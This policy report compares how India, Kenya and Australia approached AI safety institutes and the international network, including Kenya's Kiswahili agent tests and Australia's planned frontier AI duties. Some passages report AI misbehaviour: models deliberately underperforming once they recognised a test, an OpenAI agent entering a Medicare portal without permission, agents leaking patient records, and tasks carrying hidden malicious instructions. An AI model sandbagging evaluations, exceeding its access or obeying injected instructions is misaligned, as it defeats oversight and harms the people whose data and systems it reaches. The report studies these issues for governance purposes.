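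India's usual approach to foreign policy is another possible explanation. A second essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), on what an Indian institute might look like, describes India as tending to go its own way in almost every area of world affairs, including AI. In July 2026 India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, also told a UN meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI governance must take place at the UN (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026).

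Yet India does join smaller groups when it sees a benefit. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, at its own AI summit in February 2026. In November it joined nine other countries in a declaration on critical minerals, chip design and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). So a principled objection to small groups doesn't explain much. Chips and minerals have obvious economic value to India, while the network offers shared test methods, which are most useful to a country with people ready to run the tests.

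Staying out makes it harder for India to influence how others define AI safety. Shrivastava argued in October that China and the United States should not settle the rules between themselves, and that India should take part as a leader of the Global South. Sahiba had hoped that an Indian institute would be the first in the Global South and a bridge between rich and developing countries. Chaudhuri made a similar case, on the grounds that tests designed in London or San Francisco do not reflect the languages, markets and risks of poorer countries well.

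India is a plausible candidate for that role. It has a huge market that developers care about, many languages, and far more AI engineers than most developing countries. But its interests differ from theirs, and a Kenyan official could not use a Hindi benchmark to judge whether a model is safe in Kiswahili. India could more usefully share its methods, such as how to write good questions in a language with little training data, or how to find and train people to mark the answers.

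Kirti Vardhan Singh told the UN that countries in the Global South must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. Chaudhuri applied much the same standard to India, writing that it has a voice in most of the forums where countries are discussing AI standards, but that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". Kenya, with a far smaller economy and no announced institute, had by then written some of the tasks the network used to test AI agents.

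## What does Kenya's membership amount to without an institute?

Kenya takes part in the network through a diplomat, a small group of testers and some useful work in Kiswahili. No Kenyan AI safety institute is known to exist, and the government has published no plan for one. Kenya was the only African founding member in November 2024 and is still the network's only African member.

### A route through Washington

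The United States probably invited Kenya to join the network, although no invitation is public. On 24 April 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Kenya's technology minister, Eliud Owalo, announced a digital partnership at a business summit in Nairobi. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments promised to look for ways to cooperate on AI, "including potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The statement had no legal force. Five months later Raimondo helped confirm the network's founding members, including Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul statement that led to the network.

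The Kenyan press made the partnership sound more definite. The Star's *Kenya, US announce joint digital partnership* (2024) reported that the agreement would "see the establishment of the AI Safety Institute", but the official text doesn't promise this. The Star described the institute as led by President Biden, so the reporter probably meant the American one, which was already running.

Washington had several reasons to choose Kenya. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, lists Kenya's long ties with the United States, its mobile money system M-Pesa, and the Nairobi operations of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. She was writing in 2026 to argue for a new technology agreement, so her list doesn't show what Raimondo was thinking in 2024, but most of it was already true then.

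Kenya also had a suitable person to send. In March 2024 President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as his special envoy on technology. Opoku calls Kenya the first African country to create such a post in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Thigo already sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI, so an American official looking for an African partner would have found one easily.

### What Thigo said Kenya wanted

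Thigo represented Kenya at the launch in San Francisco. He said the network would help members share knowledge and avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. In its fact sheet for the meeting, NIST hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The two statements are so similar that we learn little from Thigo's about what Kenya in particular needed.

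His speech to the full meeting was a little more distinctive. He wanted shared approaches to safety that would "ensure the benefits of innovation are accessible to all nations", according to Mabonga's report for the state news agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. At a G7 ministerial meeting the same year, he similarly argued that other countries should recognise African nations as innovators and not only as consumers of AI. Kenya's stated aims, then, were a voice in the discussion and a share of the benefits. In the reported remarks, Thigo did not mention a Kenyan institute or tests in Kiswahili.

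### Who is responsible at home?

The network's rules require a government-mandated office, and Thigo's is the most likely candidate. Opoku places it within both the president's office and the foreign affairs department, and describes it as Kenya's diplomatic mission for new technologies. The office has no published budget or staff numbers for AI safety, and it is unclear whether its staff did Kenya's testing.

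The same four Kenyan names appear in the reports on both 2025 testing exercises, which suggests a stable group. Seah and colleagues credit the Kiswahili chapter to "Kenya AISI", but this doesn't prove that an institute exists. The label seems to be shorthand for whoever represents a member, since they also write "France AISI" for a French arrangement that has no legal personality.

The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts Kenya among five African states with meaningful activity on AI safety, and finds that no African country has a dedicated institute. That finding may now need qualifying, because Eswatini launched an AI standards centre in October 2026 that is meant to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

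Kenya has made plenty of AI policy since it joined the network, but none of the published plans provides for an institute:

- The national AI strategy of March 2025 has three pillars, which the OECD lists as digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Its governance chapter calls for a policy, light regulation at first, and a law once AI has matured in Kenya.
- The strategy also proposes an AI Task Force to help oversee its implementation. Thiga (2026), in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, found no timetable for this.
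- The draft AI policy of 2026 proposes a steering committee, a council set up by law, a secretariat in the technology ministry and technical working groups.
- The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would create binding rules. The published descriptions of it do not include an institute.

The council or a working group could one day take on testing, but the policy is not finished. In September 2026 an official from the ICT Security Directorate said the draft was still at the validation stage and would go to public consultation once the ministry's leaders had approved it (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy*).

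Money is another obstacle. Thiga reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The National Research Fund, the main domestic source, invited proposals on AI in 2025, but the call was for uses of AI in cultural heritage. A Kenyan institute would probably have to start with foreign money, perhaps from the companies whose models it would test.

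### A training centre and a Cabinet committee

Kenya's closest equivalent to an institute is the AI Centre of Excellence for Capacity Building in Africa, which Thigo opened in December 2025 at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), outside Nairobi. According to JKUAT, the centre develops courses, does research, supports AI policy and brings together universities, companies and government. In July 2026 the centre's head, Muliaro Wafula, signed the founding agreement of a UN-supported network of AI training centres on behalf of both the university and Thigo's office.

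An AI safety institute might also train people, but it does so in order to test models. The JKUAT centre has no announced mandate to evaluate frontier AI and has published no evaluations. Its closeness to Thigo's office still makes it a plausible home for a future testing team. Singapore made its institute out of an existing university centre, and Kenya could do the same by giving JKUAT a written mandate, a few engineers and a budget for computing.

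The second body is less like an institute. On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to steer the national strategy, coordinate policy between ministries and make Kenya a regional leader in responsible AI. In *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, welcomes the committee because the strategy had identified fragmented efforts as a problem. The committee could decide which ministry pays for what, possibly including an institute. But ministers need somebody else to test whether a chatbot gives safe answers in Kiswahili and report the results to them.

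### Kenya at the United Nations

Membership of the network is a small part of Kenya's AI diplomacy. Thigo has been one of six Africans on the UN secretary-general's 39-member advisory body on AI since October 2023, and Kenya was an original co-sponsor of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, also credits the country with helping to establish the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI. In December 2025, at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, Kenya won the first global resolution on AI and the environment. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced negotiators to remove references to AI's use of water and energy, which must have weakened it considerably. These are still real achievements for a country of Kenya's size, but they came from drafting, persuading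 and voting, which a good diplomat can do without engineers.

### Is it only status?

The first evidence for this reading is how people describe the membership. Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, calls Kenya's approach "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning" and advises other African governments to secure "seats at the tables that matter". The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* includes joining the network among the achievements behind an international honour for Thigo. Neither article judges the membership by anything Kenya had tested. This is good evidence that the seat brings prestige, but weaker evidence that Kenya took it for that reason, since neither writer was in the government.

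Over the next two years, the government produced a strategy, a training centre, a Cabinet committee and a draft policy that proposes several new bodies. None of these has the job of testing models, though the government can evidently create institutions when it wants to.

The more recent announcements follow the same pattern. In September 2026 Kenya signed a declaration on AI safety and evaluation with the American developer Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports no funding or timetable. A working agreement with Anthropic would be worth having, but Kenya would need a team to use it. The same month, Thigo described plans for another AI safety declaration, with Australia, Britain and other countries, that would focus on protecting children (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026).

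If Kenya hoped that membership would bring it closer to Washington, it has had only modest success. Munga found in June 2026 that no African country had signed one of the Trump administration's technology agreements or joined Pax Silica. The United States is now much more interested in selling AI to Kenya than in working with it on testing. When Kenyan and American officials discussed AI in February 2026, they talked about data centres, financing and the adoption of American technology.

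### What the seat has been good for

The case on the other side rests mainly on Kiswahili. The network chose languages for its joint tests partly by which ones its members' staff could speak. Other members could supply Hindi and Telugu speakers without India, but no member besides Kenya is an obvious source of Kiswahili speakers. The pilot had covered Kiswahili with a ready-made set of questions, but judging whether a longer answer is safe takes someone who can read it. Without Kenya, the network might well have left the language out.

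That would have been a loss for people outside Kenya too. Kiswahili is an official language in Tanzania and Uganda, and people use it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. But it is only one African language, and Kenya's membership has done nothing visible for Hausa or Amharic.

The Kenyan testers produced the most complete results in the July 2025 exercise on AI agents. A pass meant the agent had handled a risky task safely.

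| Kiswahili tasks | Larger closed model | Smaller open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 49.4% | 15.6% |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 51.9% | 24.1% |
| All tasks | 50.6% | 19.9% |

These scores are poor mainly because the agents were unreliable in every language, not because the tasks were in Kiswahili. South Korea's testers recorded pass rates of about 60% and 24% for the same two models in English, and 40% and 20% in Korean. The scores also overstate the danger, because many of the Kiswahili tasks on leaks failed for technical reasons, such as a file that did not exist.

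The testers' notes are more useful than the totals. The smaller model often switched to English, and it was especially likely to help with impersonation and phishing, the subjects of the tasks Kenya wrote. The larger model was safer, but it gave out patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had agreed, which would matter to a Kenyan hospital thinking of buying such an agent.

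The larger model passed all 13 of the Kiswahili fraud tasks that contained a hidden malicious instruction. This looks odd, because Australia's testers gave the same model 31% in English and 8% in Mandarin on this kind of task. The hidden instructions may not have worked in Kiswahili, or the Kenyan markers may have been more lenient. There was no second team of Kiswahili speakers to check the result.

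The automated judges could not settle the question either. They disagreed with the Kenyan markers on about 40% of all the Kiswahili answers, and the developer of one judge says its model supports only English. The findings therefore rely heavily on the judgment of four people.

### Methods without a laboratory

Kenya's testers have had practice in writing tasks, applying a shared marking guide and discussing difficult cases with more experienced colleagues. Membership less clearly gave Kenya access to the methods, because Singapore published the prompts and software from the language exercise for anyone to download, including non-members. Members gain experience and some say in what the network tests. Both are worth having, but they depend on the people who took part.

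There is also no published sign that Kenya has used the methods at home, for instance to test a bank's chatbot or an AI service that a ministry wants to buy. Orembo (2026), who sits on the technical committee developing the national AI policy, regards the membership as an encouraging first step but argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test the systems it imports.

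Orembo also objects that the institutes concentrate on what a model is capable of, while many of the harms she sees in Africa come from how people use it. A lender's software may shut informal workers out of credit, or a medical translation tool may fail in a language nobody tested it in. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms. Her objection applies less to the network's joint exercises than to the institutes' own work, because the exercises covered ordinary harms such as fraud and leaked records in Kiswahili. But the exercises used general models with simulated tools, so they could not show how a particular lender in Nairobi treats its customers.

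On this evidence, the more generous reading is right about 2025, when Kenya did work that the network needed and that a country interested only in a seat could have skipped. The less generous reading fits the period since then better, partly because the network has held no new joint exercise for Kenya to contribute to. Without an institute, Kenya's testers have also had no public programme of their own to continue.

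The Kenyan contributors recommended investing in better automated judges for Swahili and in annotators fluent in the language. Neither would require a new institute or cost much. Kenya has not published a budget for either.

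## Why did Australia announce its institute so late, and what has it become?

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit and a year after it became a founding member of the network. The government has given no clear reason for the wait. Most likely it spent the time deciding whether to pass a general law on AI, and turned to an institute once it had decided against one. The institute has operated since about mid-2026 as a small part of the industry department. In November 2026 the government proposed that the institute work alongside a new regulator with power to penalise frontier AI companies, but it has not yet introduced a bill in Parliament.

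### Two years of other plans

Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. Neither required it to set up an institute, but other signatories were setting up theirs. *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, later described Australia's institute as a counterpart to those.

Campaigners had been asking for an institute since 2023, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a release from Australians for AI Safety. In March 2025 hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens called on the government to create one and to adopt guardrails for high-risk AI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, had said that Australia "desperately" needed a safety institute. The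 Business Council of Australia also supported the idea, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Creating an institute was probably easier for the government than adopting guardrails, because an institute that tests models and gives advice places little burden on companies, whereas guardrails would bind them.

The government had been working on the guardrails too. In Labor's previous term, Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had proposed mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for such uses across the whole economy. Dickinson (2024) reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* that the committee wanted the law to cover general-purpose models, including the kind behind ChatGPT.

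Labor won the next election, but Husic lost his post, and the new government came under pressure to pause work on the guardrails. By the time it announced the institute, it had reportedly dropped its plans for an AI Act, although Husic still backed one in public. ABC News (2026) reported that the institute followed a decision to move away from a single act, a central AI regulator and an expert advisory body. The government would rely on existing regulators instead.

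This sequence explains the timing fairly well. While a central regulator was still possible, ministers had a reason not to give AI testing to another office. Once they left AI to the privacy, consumer and online safety regulators, those bodies needed someone to tell them what new models could do. Australia could also take part in the network's tests without an institute, so waiting did it little harm internationally.

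But no minister is known to have explained the delay this way, and indecision would also fit the dates. The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said the announcement "does not make up for Labor's dithering". The government was also slow to reply to the Senate committee, tabling its response on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the committee's final report (Australian Government, 2026).

The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* comes closest to giving an official reason for the delay. In it, ministers said they were calibrating their approach carefully to gain the most from AI while reducing its risks. That might justify cautious laws, but it hardly justifies two years without an office to study the risks. The ministers cited no findings from the British or American institute, and presented the new body mainly as a way to keep Australians safe and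 give them the confidence to use AI.

### Did Australia join the network twice?

Australia had been a member of the network for a year when the ministers announced the institute, but some accounts said it was about to join. The campaigners made this mistake, and so did another law firm's note, Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*. In their own release, the ministers promised only that the institute would collaborate with the network.

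The confusion may have arisen from wording like HSF Kramer's, which describes the institute, rather than the country, as joining "other similar bodies". Australia already had its seat, and the new institute took over the work. The Australian AI Safety Institute's web page now correctly describes Australia as a founding member.

### A branch of the industry department

The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's advertisement for someone to run it, *General Manager AI Safety Institute SES Band 1*, described the institute as "not a regulator" and "not a statutory body", which means that no act of Parliament created it or gives it powers.

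The institute aims to test new models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and influence how people develop, use and govern AI. It has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and with CSIRO, the national science agency.

The ministers also said that the institute would have the capability to ensure that AI companies obey Australian law, which overstates its powers. If the institute found that a popular AI agent was giving customers' records to strangers, it could not order the developer to fix the agent. It could alert the privacy regulator, which could investigate. The National AI Centre, which advises businesses on using AI, could turn the finding into guidance for firms that had bought the agent.

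Sources differ slightly on the institute's funding. ABC News reported A$29.9 million over four years, while Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gave A$29.4 million over the same period. Neither explained the difference or said when the four years begin. The gap hardly matters, since half a million dollars over four years might pay for one specialist. Either figure is roughly A$7.4 million a year.

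The department advertised for a general manager, a post at the lowest of the three senior public service grades. It wanted someone who knew the science of AI safety, including how to test frontier models, and who could deal with overseas developers and Australia's intelligence agencies. The manager would lead a branch of technical experts together with teams for policy, coordination and engagement.

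Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, started as the institute's head in May 2026. She has advised the Queensland government on AI risk and co-written a framework for governments' use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She was also chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems. She helped the air force introduce its first AI system to run live inside an aircraft, which she described as "a helper, not a decider". She remains the air force's lead on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*.

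Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, had hoped for somebody else, asking on the day of the announcement for a leader "focused on the safety of frontier AI development and with credibility in Silicon Valley". CW, the journalist who broke the news of the appointment, called Conroy very qualified in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, but thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with deep technical expertise signalled what the government wanted.

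Conroy's record is strongest on how organisations should use AI, and she can hire engineers to run tests. According to ASPI's *S. Kate Conroy*, she has specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, which helps in judging whether a difference between two scores means anything. Noetel's point about Silicon Valley is harder to answer, because an institute without legal powers has to persuade American companies to give it access to their models, and Conroy has spent most of her career in government, defence and universities.

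### When did it open, and what has it done?

The government had planned to open the institute in early 2026, but in the last week of May, ABC News could identify only one confirmed member, Conroy. The department described her as general manager for AI governance and said that her team was "working to establish" the institute and that it would be "operational soon".

By 14 July Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, was describing research already under way. The next day a government release, reproduced in the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), referred to the institute's "recent establishment". The institute therefore began operating between late May and mid-July, six to eight months after the announcement, though no exact opening date is public.

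Its first two known projects are partnerships. In one, it is working with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when AI agents deal with each other without supervision. For example, one company's purchasing agent might negotiate with another's sales agent and agree to terms that neither company would have approved. Testing each agent alone could easily miss this problem.

The institute is working with CSIRO on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with their users' values and goals. Weatherall noted experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did badly. This is a problem for any institute, because a model that hides an ability during a test looks safer than it is.

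The institute also sponsors the AI Safety Forum, an annual gathering of researchers, officials and companies, and takes part in the network. It has memoranda of understanding with frontier AI developers, but its web page doesn't name the companies or give the terms on which the institute can test their models.

None of this is a published test of a frontier model by the institute itself. The network ran the joint exercises listed on the institute's web page, and all of them came out before the government announced the institute.

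### Frontier dangers or present harms?

Before the institute opened, researchers disagreed about what it should study. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland and MIT, wanted a clear mission centred on frontier AI and on risks of severe or catastrophic harm. He accepted that other problems deserved attention, but did not think this institute should work on them. Noetel made a similar argument, saying that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and with getting people to use AI.

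Others wanted the institute to start with harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, scams, privacy breaches and opaque decisions by companies and officials. Weatherall added fake nude images and chatbots that had isolated teenagers and encouraged them to harm themselves. Many victims of these harms could not afford to take a developer to court.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government made the institute responsible for both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build them, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the models. Conroy repeated this at the AI Safety Forum in July 2026 and promised particular attention to harms that affect the most marginalised people. At the same event, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, called the institute "a national testing capability" and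 warned that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving.

Noetel's argument looked stronger a week later, on 20 July, when ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. According to a summary by Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, the list included a legal duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, workplace safety, and surveillance pricing, where a seller uses data about customers to set a price for each of them. Other departments and regulators can do most of this work, but none of them is responsible for finding out whether the next frontier model will escape its developer's control. However, a consumer regulator may need technical help to prove that a pricing system discriminates, and the institute is the obvious place to ask.

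The choice would matter less if the institute had more money. Walsh thought its main difficulty would be giving "meaningful support and advice" with the funding it had. Failure First reported a January 2026 survey of 139 AI safety professionals, 77% of whom recommended funding of at least A$25 million a year, more than three times what the institute gets. Good Ancestors, the think tank that ran the survey, had campaigned for the institute, and some respondents might hope to work there or receive its grants. The figure is therefore a better guide to what specialists would like than to what the job costs.

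Computing power probably constrains the institute more than salaries do. Failure First predicted that, for the foreseeable future, the institute would need the developers' own equipment to examine the inner workings of the largest models. It can still test how a model behaves, as most institutes do.

Speakers at the July forum strongly supported a much larger budget, according to Weatherall, who compared the institute's funding with the far larger British funding. She did not report any promise of more money from Charlton. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee also recommended an increase, but the government had not announced one by early December.

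### The agreement with Britain

On 25 May 2026 Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra. Britain's science ministry (DSIT) sets out the terms in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The two institutes will exchange information on what frontier AI can do, including how it could help people carry out cyber-attacks or defend against them. They will also research new risks and develop good practice in testing. The agreement allows for staff exchanges, but the ministry announced no numbers or dates.

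Britain was making an agreement with an institute that had not opened, so Australia was likely to get most of the benefit at first. The British institute was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An Australian tester who spent a few months with that team would learn things its reports leave out, such as which tests failed and why.

In return, Australia could offer its researchers' experience of running models in both of the network's 2025 exercises. Its work on how agents behave together would also interest Britain. But DSIT did not mention any right for Australia to see the models that developers share with Britain, or any joint test of a particular model. Canada and Britain have not announced a joint test either, although their partnership is older.

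### The return of binding rules

The government changed course less than eight months after it announced an institute in place of an AI Act. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The July plans dealt largely with data centres, their use of energy and water, and the rights of artists and journalists. They included safety requirements, but the government had not yet proposed the detailed duties for frontier developers that it announced in November.

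Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) reported in *From patchwork to playbook* that on 20 August both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. So the return to legislation began before the public knew of any AI attack on an Australian government website.

That attack had already happened on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for figures on the national health insurance scheme, and took information without permission. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the information was not sensitive personal data, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

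The developer's delay in reporting its agent's misconduct did more to change policy than the damage did. Australia had no rule that clearly required developers to report such misconduct within a set time, and the government could not protect its other websites from an agent it did not know about. The government ordered a rapid review by several agencies, led by the prime minister's department.

The joint committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to those models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting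 of similar incidents.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and announced its plan for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for companies that want to operate in Australia:

- They would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use.
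- They would have to identify and manage serious risks.
- They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models.
- They would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents.
- They would have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
- They would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

Each duty matches a recommendation in the committee's letter. Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", according to Boston 25 News. That overstates Australia's position, because the EU's AI Act already covers general-purpose models. Of the other four countries in this report, only France has such rules, through the EU.

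The duty to report would have helped with the Medicare breach only once OpenAI had noticed it, so the security controls and the outside evaluations matter as much as the deadline. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it should not.

### What is proposed, and what is law?

Almost everything in the November plan is still a proposal. By early December 2026, the position was as follows.

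| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Privacy, consumer, online safety and other general laws | In force; existing regulators apply them to AI |
| AI Safety Institute | Working, but with no statute or powers of its own |
| Six duties for frontier AI companies | Announced policy; no draft bill |
| AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | Announced policy; no draft bill |
| New crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | An option that the government has agreed to consider |
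| Evaluators placed inside AI companies | Recommended by the joint committee |
| More money for the institute | Recommended by the joint committee |

The proposed crime would apply to a company whose model did something harmful if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not opened a criminal investigation. Hacking offences are hard to apply here partly because they usually depend on what a person meant to do, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended this intrusion.

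The government also has to define a frontier AI company, but it has described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability. Piper Alderman noted that a legal test could use the amount of computing behind a model, its abilities or the company's revenue. A test based on computing is easy to apply but may miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous. A test based on abilities fits the purpose better, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it.

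Ministers have been clearer, though not entirely clear, about who would do what. The regulator would enforce the duties, and the institute would supply technical expertise and follow changes in global standards. Officials told Information Age that the institute would also carry out the independent assessments. If the drafted law includes that role, the institute will go from asking companies for access to testing models that they must hand over by law. None of the other four countries has proposed this for its own institute.

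Under this arrangement, a bad result could also lead to a penalty for a company or the loss of its Australian business, so its lawyers would examine the method for weaknesses. Because its tests might end up in court, the institute would have to rule out scoring errors like those in the network's pilot before publishing a result.

The institute's place in the industry department could also become a problem. The government wants AI companies to train their models in Australia, partly because it expects this to give the authorities more access and influence. The minister for industry would then be responsible both for attracting a company and for the office that tests its models. A separate regulator would decide penalties instead of the department, but the evidence would still come from inside the department.

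The joint committee published its final report in late November, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. Evaluators could then see how a company responds when an agent misbehaves during training, which they could not learn from the finished model alone.

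For companies that train their models abroad, the committee suggested meeting the same requirement through the network of AI safety institutes and related bodies. This is sensible in principle, since developers would not want to host a resident inspector from every country. But network membership does not include such access, so Australia would have to negotiate it with individual governments, probably starting with Britain and the United States.

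The institute will also need staff. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, called for clear requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents, and asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" His society represents technology workers and would gain from such requirements, but the question is reasonable because the institute had one confirmed member in May.

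The government expects to publish more details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them to Parliament in 2027. Until they become law, the institute can test a frontier model only if it is already available or its developer agrees.

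## Did the later countries learn from the first institutes, or join to be seen as members?

The wish to be counted among the countries with an AI safety institute best explains when Canada, France and India announced theirs, but it explains less of what they did next. There is little evidence that any of the five governments studied the first institutes' results before acting. France mostly gave a name to testing it already did, Australia mostly filled the gap left by a law it had abandoned, Kenya joined the network without setting up a new body, and India has done little since its announcement.

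### What would learning and emulation look like?

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why so many governments privatised industries, opened their markets and held free elections within a few decades. The simplest explanation was that each government had decided independently. If that was wrong, they saw four ways one country's choice could affect another's: coercion by a stronger country, competition for trade and investment, learning, and emulation.

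In their account, learning is a change in beliefs that follows new evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an institute would be useful, meaning that it would find dangers her government would otherwise miss. She expects a useful institute to have an 80% chance of publishing a revealing test in its first year, and a useless one a 40% chance. If Britain's institute publishes such a test, her estimate rises to 67% by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 25%. So governments that learn should be more likely to create institutes after successes abroad and less likely after failures.

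Emulation doesn't depend on results in this way, so a government may adopt a policy for symbolic reasons even if it can't carry it out. Simmons and colleagues give the example of labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate learning from imitation by studying smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They argued that a city that learns looks at the policy and its effects, while a city that imitates looks at who adopted it. They measured the chance to learn by the share of a state's population living in cities that already had a restriction, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had one, which for Oakland meant San Francisco.

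The study found evidence of both learning and imitation among cities. Imitation came quickly and then faded, while learning had a longer effect because evidence about a policy stays useful for years. Larger cities were better at learning and less inclined to imitate, probably because they had more professional staff. If national governments behave like cities, a country that was imitating others should have announced an institute soon after the Bletchley summit, and one with a strong civil service should have been more willing to wait for results from the first institutes.

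Sociologists have reason to expect that the later institutes copied a good deal from the first ones. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, gave three causes for organisations in the same field growing so alike: political pressure, copying under uncertainty, and the shared training and habits of professionals. Uncertainty was high for AI safety institutes, because there was no agreement on what an institute should achieve and nobody fully understood the models it would test.

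None of this work is about AI safety institutes. Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes might be the first institutions for governing AI that several governments had built to a similar pattern, but they did not study why. Five countries are too few for the statistical methods that Shipan and Volden used. The rest of this section compares four kinds of evidence, which can make one explanation more likely than the other but cannot prove either.

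### Why are they hard to tell apart?

Learning is hard to distinguish from emulation because in both cases a government acts after others have, and it may announce the same thing in the same words. It is even harder when nobody can measure a policy's success. Shipan and Volden suggested that officials may then treat the policy's spread as a sign that it works, as long as nobody repeals it. That was reasonable for smoking restrictions, because health researchers had separate evidence that the restrictions worked. Shipan and Volden accepted that it is harder to say what anyone has learned when such evidence is missing.

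An official in 2025 might have reasoned that ten governments had an AI safety institute or something like one, and that none had closed it. This is a kind of learning. But if most of the ten had reasoned the same way, their example is almost no evidence about whether institutes make AI safer.

Officials also learn from some countries more than others. A Canadian official can more easily call a colleague in London than study what Japan did, and Simmons and colleagues conceded that learning through such channels is hard to separate from emulation. They also described a study by Lee and Strang of rich countries that cut their public workforces. Those governments took notice of evidence that cuts, which were in fashion, helped the economy, and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did.

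Governments may also reach the same answer independently because they face the same problem. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of the AI systems they use, makes this point about similar registers that appear at similar times. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave governments much the same worry. That worry can explain why so many wanted technical advice, but not why several gave the institutes providing it the same English name and no regulatory power.

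Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons concluded in later work that textbook learning needs more information than governments can realistically gather, and they found strong support for competition and emulation instead. It is therefore fairer to ask whether a government looked at the evidence it could get than whether it learned perfectly.

### How close were the announcements to summits?

The dates are the strongest evidence for emulation.

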